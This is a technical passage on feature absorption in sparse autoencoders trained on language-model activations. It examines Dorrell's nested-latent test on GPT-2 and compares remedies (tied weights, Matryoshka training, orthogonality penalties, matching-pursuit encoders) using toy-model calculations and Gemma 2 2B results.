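The loss calculation does not fully explain these results. When latents are fully separate, an exact L0 penalty provides no gradient towards absorption, yet the Gemma Scope SAEs, which have an L0 penalty, absorb features. Perhaps the latents are never fully separate during training. A latent for "short" may take up part of the "starts with S" direction while the parent latent is still forming and reconstructs that direction poorly. The language-model results don't test this.

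### Looking for nested latents in GPT-2

Dorrell tested a different prediction, that an optimal L1 dictionary should contain no latent that fires only when another one does, unless the two share a decoder direction. The test used an L1 SAE with 24,576 latents and unit-norm decoders, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with OpenWebText. Dorrell compared every pair among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of about 65,000 tokens of similar text. None of these 14 million pairs violated the prediction, nor did any of the 77 million pairs obtained by lowering the cutoff to 0.2 per cent.

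The condition can fail, as Dorrell showed by applying the same SAE to activations from other layers.

| Layer of GPT-2 small | Pairs that violated the condition |
|---|---|
| 4 | 146 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0 |
| 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 3 |

All the violations were strict hierarchies. Of the 22 at layer 6, 18 involved the same parent latent. At that layer, this latent fired on all tokens near the start of a passage, so other latents that fired only near the start became its children. At layer 8, it fired on between 6 and 38 per cent of those tokens.

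Unfamiliar text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. In the French and German text, the parents were latents that had responded to foreign words in English text, and the children were latents for ordinary English grammar. On the training distribution, the children had almost always fired without these parents.

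The check supports the claim that L1 training avoids nested latents. Dorrell's data also suggest that the SAE was close to an optimum in another respect. At an optimum, the L1 penalty leaves a predictable shortfall along the direction of each active latent. Dorrell calculated a median shortfall of 2.32 from the training settings, and the measured median was 2.38.

The check does not show that absorption is why nested latents are missing, because a pair of unrelated latents also passes, and a single token on which the child fires without its parent can be enough for any pair to pass. The cutoff of 0.2 per cent of tokens also limits the check mainly to pairs of common latents. A latent for one word, such as "short", would usually fire on far fewer tokens than that, so the check probably leaves out most children of the kind that Chanin and colleagues found.

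Comparing an L1 SAE with one designed to keep parent latents active would be more informative. If the second SAE contained nested pairs on its own training data and the L1 SAE did not, the difference would come from the training objective rather than a lack of hierarchy in the model.

### Where each remedy interferes

Most proposed remedies add a penalty for absorption, which otherwise has none in a strict hierarchy. The table lists which step of the argument each remedy is meant to block.

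| Change | Step it is meant to block |
|---|---|
| Tied encoder and decoder weights | The parent latent gains an exception in its encoder but not in its decoder. |
| Matryoshka training | The parent latent goes silent without increasing the reconstruction error. |
| Orthogonality penalty | The child latent's decoder takes on the parent direction at no cost. |
| Sequential encoder | The parent latent responds to the original input, including what the child latent already explains. |

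None of these changes removes the pressure for sparsity. If one reduces absorption, it shows that absorption depends on the step the change blocks. That supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't isolate sparsity as the cause of absorption.

### Tied weights

Tied weights rule out the absorbed parent latent because its encoder and decoder directions differ. If the shared direction is f_P, the latent responds equally to the parent alone and to parent and child together, so no bias can turn it off for only one of them. If the shared direction is f_P − f_C, the latent subtracts some of the child from the reconstruction whenever the parent appears alone, even though the child is absent.

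In the four-feature toy model, this reconstruction error is far larger than the possible reduction in the sparsity penalty. A parent latent with the direction (f_P − f_C)/√2 can reconstruct only half the squared length of f_P. Since the parent occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs, the average error would be 0.1 unless another latent corrected it, while full absorption reduced the sparsity penalty by less than 0.000001. *Broken Latents* reports that a tied SAE recovered all four features. It also recovered a parent and two children when it had more latents than features.

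Tying the weights doesn't remove every incentive to mix features, though. Suppose the two latents have the perpendicular directions (f_P − f_C)/√2 and (f_P + f_C)/√2. On the parent alone, both fire at 0.71 and their child components cancel. When both features are present, only the latent for the sum fires, at 1.41. The reconstruction is exact each time. The total activations compare as follows:

| Input | Separate latents | Mixed latents |
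|---|---|---|
| f_P | 1 | 1.41 |
| f_P + f_C | 2 | 1.41 |

If shrinkage is negligible, the mixed pair has the lower L1 penalty when the child is present on more than about 41 per cent of the parent's occurrences. In the toy model, the child was present on 20 per cent of them. Even above 41 per cent, training could remain at the correct solution, because a small rotation from the separate latents towards the mixed pair increases the penalty. This calculation is not from *Broken Latents*, and the mixture it describes differs from absorption because the parent alone activates two latents.

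In the toy models, tied weights failed when the SAE had fewer latents than features. Such an SAE cannot reconstruct everything, and mixing a parent into its children's latents reduces the error. The shortage caused mixing only when some features implied others. When all 20 features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs with five latents recovered the five features that contributed most to the error.

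*Broken Latents* also describes tied JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs still showed problematic patterns, but the paper gives no absorption rates for them. Hedging could explain the patterns, because a language model probably has more features than any practical SAE has latents. The toy result supports the encoder's role in the absorption argument, but the Gemma result is weak evidence on whether sparsity is the cause, because it doesn't separate absorption from hedging.

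### Matryoshka SAEs

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls, has its latents in a fixed order. The first group has to reconstruct the input without the later latents, then a larger group that includes the first has to do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. With M as the set of group sizes, the reconstruction loss is:

Σ ‖x − (b_dec + z_1d_1 + … + z_md_m)‖², summed over all m in M

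For Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues used groups of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents, and used BatchTopK to limit the number of active latents. In their toy model, they drew the group sizes at random during training.

Suppose a group includes the parent latent but not the child latent. On f_P + f_C, a parent latent that fires normally reconstructs f_P and leaves an error of 1 for the missing f_C. If absorption stops the parent latent from firing, the child latent can't compensate from outside the group, so the group reconstructs neither feature and the error is 2.

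We can include this added error in the earlier calculation for an L1 penalty counted once. If absorption weakens the parent latent by δ, the smaller group's error rises by δ² on every joint input. For small δ, the penalty falls by about λδ, so the best δ is about λ/2, which is negligible under a weak penalty. Full absorption gives a lower loss than no absorption only if 0.586λ is greater than 1, or λ is above about 1.7. This is close to 2, where latents for single features stop firing. The child's frequency cancels out, so the protection against absorption is as strong for rare words as for common ones.

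The protection depends on the parent latent first appearing in a smaller group than the child latent. If both first appear in the same group, absorption can still occur without increasing the reconstruction error. The child latent might also come first. Suppose the parent feature has size 1 and is active on 25 per cent of inputs, while the child has size 3 and is active on 5 per cent. The child accounts for more squared length on average, 0.45 compared with 0.25, so a small first group might learn a latent for the child before one for the parent. That latent could then absorb the parent.

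On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Average latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The nested losses increased training time by about 50 per cent. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the language model, its prediction loss was comparable at higher L0s, despite the slightly worse reconstruction. The Matryoshka decoder directions were also less similar to one another, as one would expect if fewer latents contained a shared parent direction. In the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a latent that fired on female names without skipping particular ones, alongside latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

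The drop in variance explained is also consistent with the explanation. At the same L0, an SAE that keeps its parent latents active can use fewer latents for other features. Requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the input could also reduce accuracy, so avoiding absorption may not account for all of the two-point drop.

Both SAEs used the same number of active latents, so a difference in sparsity can't explain the tenfold drop in absorption. Sparsity is therefore not enough to produce much absorption when an inactive parent latent separately increases the loss. Changing the training objective on the same language model nearly removed absorption, which supports the idea that absorption comes from the objective. The result doesn't prove that the sparsity penalty makes absorption optimal, because the nested losses could also help training avoid poor solutions.

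### Whether the small groups learn clean parents

Matryoshka training relies on a small group of latents learning parent features without their children. *Broken Latents* challenges this with an SAE that has a single latent. The parent occurs on 30 per cent of inputs, and each of its two children occurs on 40 per cent of those. The latent learned a mixture of all three features and excluded a fourth, independent feature. Tying the weights gave nearly the same result.

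This is hedging, and the Matryoshka objective encourages it because the smaller groups have too few latents. If the two children occur independently and the decoder bias has no effect, the best single direction contains each child at about 48 per cent of the parent's strength.

The mixture can spread to later latents. When one child is present, the parent latent also adds a little of the other child to the reconstruction, and the first child's latent then has to subtract it. In their toy model, Bussmann and colleagues found small non-zero similarities between latents and features those latents should not represent, although the latents matched the features far more cleanly than in the standard SAE.

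The severity of this problem depends on how often each child occurs. *Broken Latents* notes that it should be milder when the parent occurs much more often alone than with any particular child. It can also be mild when the parent always occurs with a child, if there are many possible children. Suppose every input with the parent contains exactly one of N equally common children. The best single latent then includes each child at 1/N of the parent's strength, so the angle between its direction and the true parent direction has tangent 1/√N. This angle is 27° with four children and 1.8° with 1,000. A latent for "starts with S", which has many children, may therefore point almost exactly in the parent direction, while a latent for a concept with a few common subtypes may not.

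In the toy model, the true parent direction is known, and the latent misses it. Someone who used the latent to remove the parent would also remove some of each child. One could still argue that this mixture of parent and child directions is reasonable. If a parent usually occurs with one of a few children, the inputs form clusters that point in similar directions, and a latent that means "one of these clusters" would naturally point towards their average.

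The low absorption score doesn't settle this objection. Hedging makes the parent latent respond positively to its children, so it is more likely to fire on them. The latent can therefore pass a test for missed activations even though its decoder still mixes parent and child features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds another limitation, which is that the general early latents may differ between training runs and sparsity levels.

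### Orthogonality penalties

Another approach is to penalise similar decoder directions. If the parent and child features are perpendicular, the decoder directions of their latents have a cosine similarity of 0 when the latents are separate and 0.71 under full absorption. A simple version adds μ cos² θ to the loss for each pair of latents, where θ is the angle between their decoder directions and μ is the penalty's weight.

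If the parent latent points along f_P and the child latent tilts towards it by φ, this cost is μ sin² φ. Inputs with the child alone add an error of q_C sin² φ, which has the same form. For a small tilt in a strict hierarchy, the best angle is therefore:

φ ≈ λq_PC / (2μ)

The orthogonality penalty thus has the same effect as if the child sometimes occurred without its parent, with μ in place of the missing probability q_C. The penalty for a tilt is the same however rare the child is, but absorption reduces the sparsity loss less for rarer children. Even a small μ should therefore prevent rare children, such as individual words, from absorbing the parent.

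The calculation assumes that the true features are perpendicular. If a model represents two related concepts with overlapping directions, the orthogonality penalty would push their latents away from the correct directions. Perpendicular latents can also be wrong, as the mixed pair (f_P − f_C)/√2 and (f_P + f_C)/√2 shows. *Broken Latents* makes this point about its tied SAE with too few latents, which mixed features. Those latents were already perpendicular, so an orthogonality penalty would not have helped.

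*Broken Latents* instead added a loss that applies when a latent fires weakly. The mixed latents had several distinct peaks in their activation strengths, with a high one when the main feature was present and a low one when only the absorbed parent was. Whenever a latent fired below 70 per cent of its recent maximum, the loss penalised it for not being perpendicular to the input. This pushed the parent direction out of the child latents.

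In the first toy test, the method recovered all five features that the SAE had room for. In the second, the parent feature contributed the most to the reconstruction error. The method cleaned the child latents but left the parent with no latent. It has not worked well on language models, possibly because the peaks overlap or each latent has absorbed too many features.

The toy results support the claim that absorption needs a child latent that can include the parent direction with little added loss. They are weaker evidence that sparsity causes absorption, because the SAE had too few latents and minimizing reconstruction error also encouraged mixing features.

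### Sequential encoders

*From Flat to Hierarchical* replaces the standard one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time. The resulting MP-SAE works as follows:

1. Start with the input, minus a bias, as the residual.
2. Find the latent whose decoder direction has the largest dot product with the residual.
3. Add that latent's contribution to the reconstruction and subtract it from the residual.
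4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.

After each step of MP-SAE's encoding, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so the next latent must capture something that direction did not. Costa, Fel and colleagues argue that this suits hierarchies in which parents and children are perpendicular but features on the same level can overlap. On their synthetic trees, MP-SAE was the only design that preserved both the similarities within levels and the separation between levels. They report that even SAEs trained with a hierarchical objective like Matryoshka's did not.

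But choosing latents in sequence doesn't by itself prevent absorption. Suppose a dictionary has the absorbed directions f_P and (f_P + f_C)/√2. When only the parent is present, the algorithm chooses f_P, which leaves no residual. When both features are present, it chooses the combined direction, because that direction's dot product with the input is 1.41, compared with 1 for f_P. This also leaves no residual, so every input needs only one step. A dictionary with separate directions needs two steps for the joint input, so a limit of one step leaves an error of 1. The algorithm also makes absorption easier, because the parent latent can stay inactive on joint inputs without a negative component in an encoder.

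With enough steps for every feature, both dictionaries can reconstruct inputs of fixed size exactly, so absorption has no advantage. If the sizes vary, separate latents are better. Suppose the parent has size 1.2 and the child has size 1. The absorbed dictionary's first step adds 1.1 of each feature, which is too much of the child. A second step can add the missing 0.1 of the parent, but it can't remove the extra child. Separate latents reconstruct both features exactly in two steps.

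What the MP-SAE result implies about sparsity therefore depends on the number of steps. If the SAE had enough steps for all the features in an input, it had little pressure to use fewer latents, so its success fits the explanation. If it had too few steps, the explanation would predict absorption, and the success would count against it. This could be tested by training MP-SAEs on the same tree with different numbers of steps and checking whether absorption appears when there are fewer steps than features in an input.

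Dorrell's analysis also suggests that a better encoder alone would not prevent absorption, because separate parent and child latents fail his condition even with ideal activations. The experiments with MP-SAE on larger models used vision and vision-language models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. MP-SAE found meaningful structure in these models, but the experiments did not test for the first-letter failures that Chanin and colleagues measured in language models.
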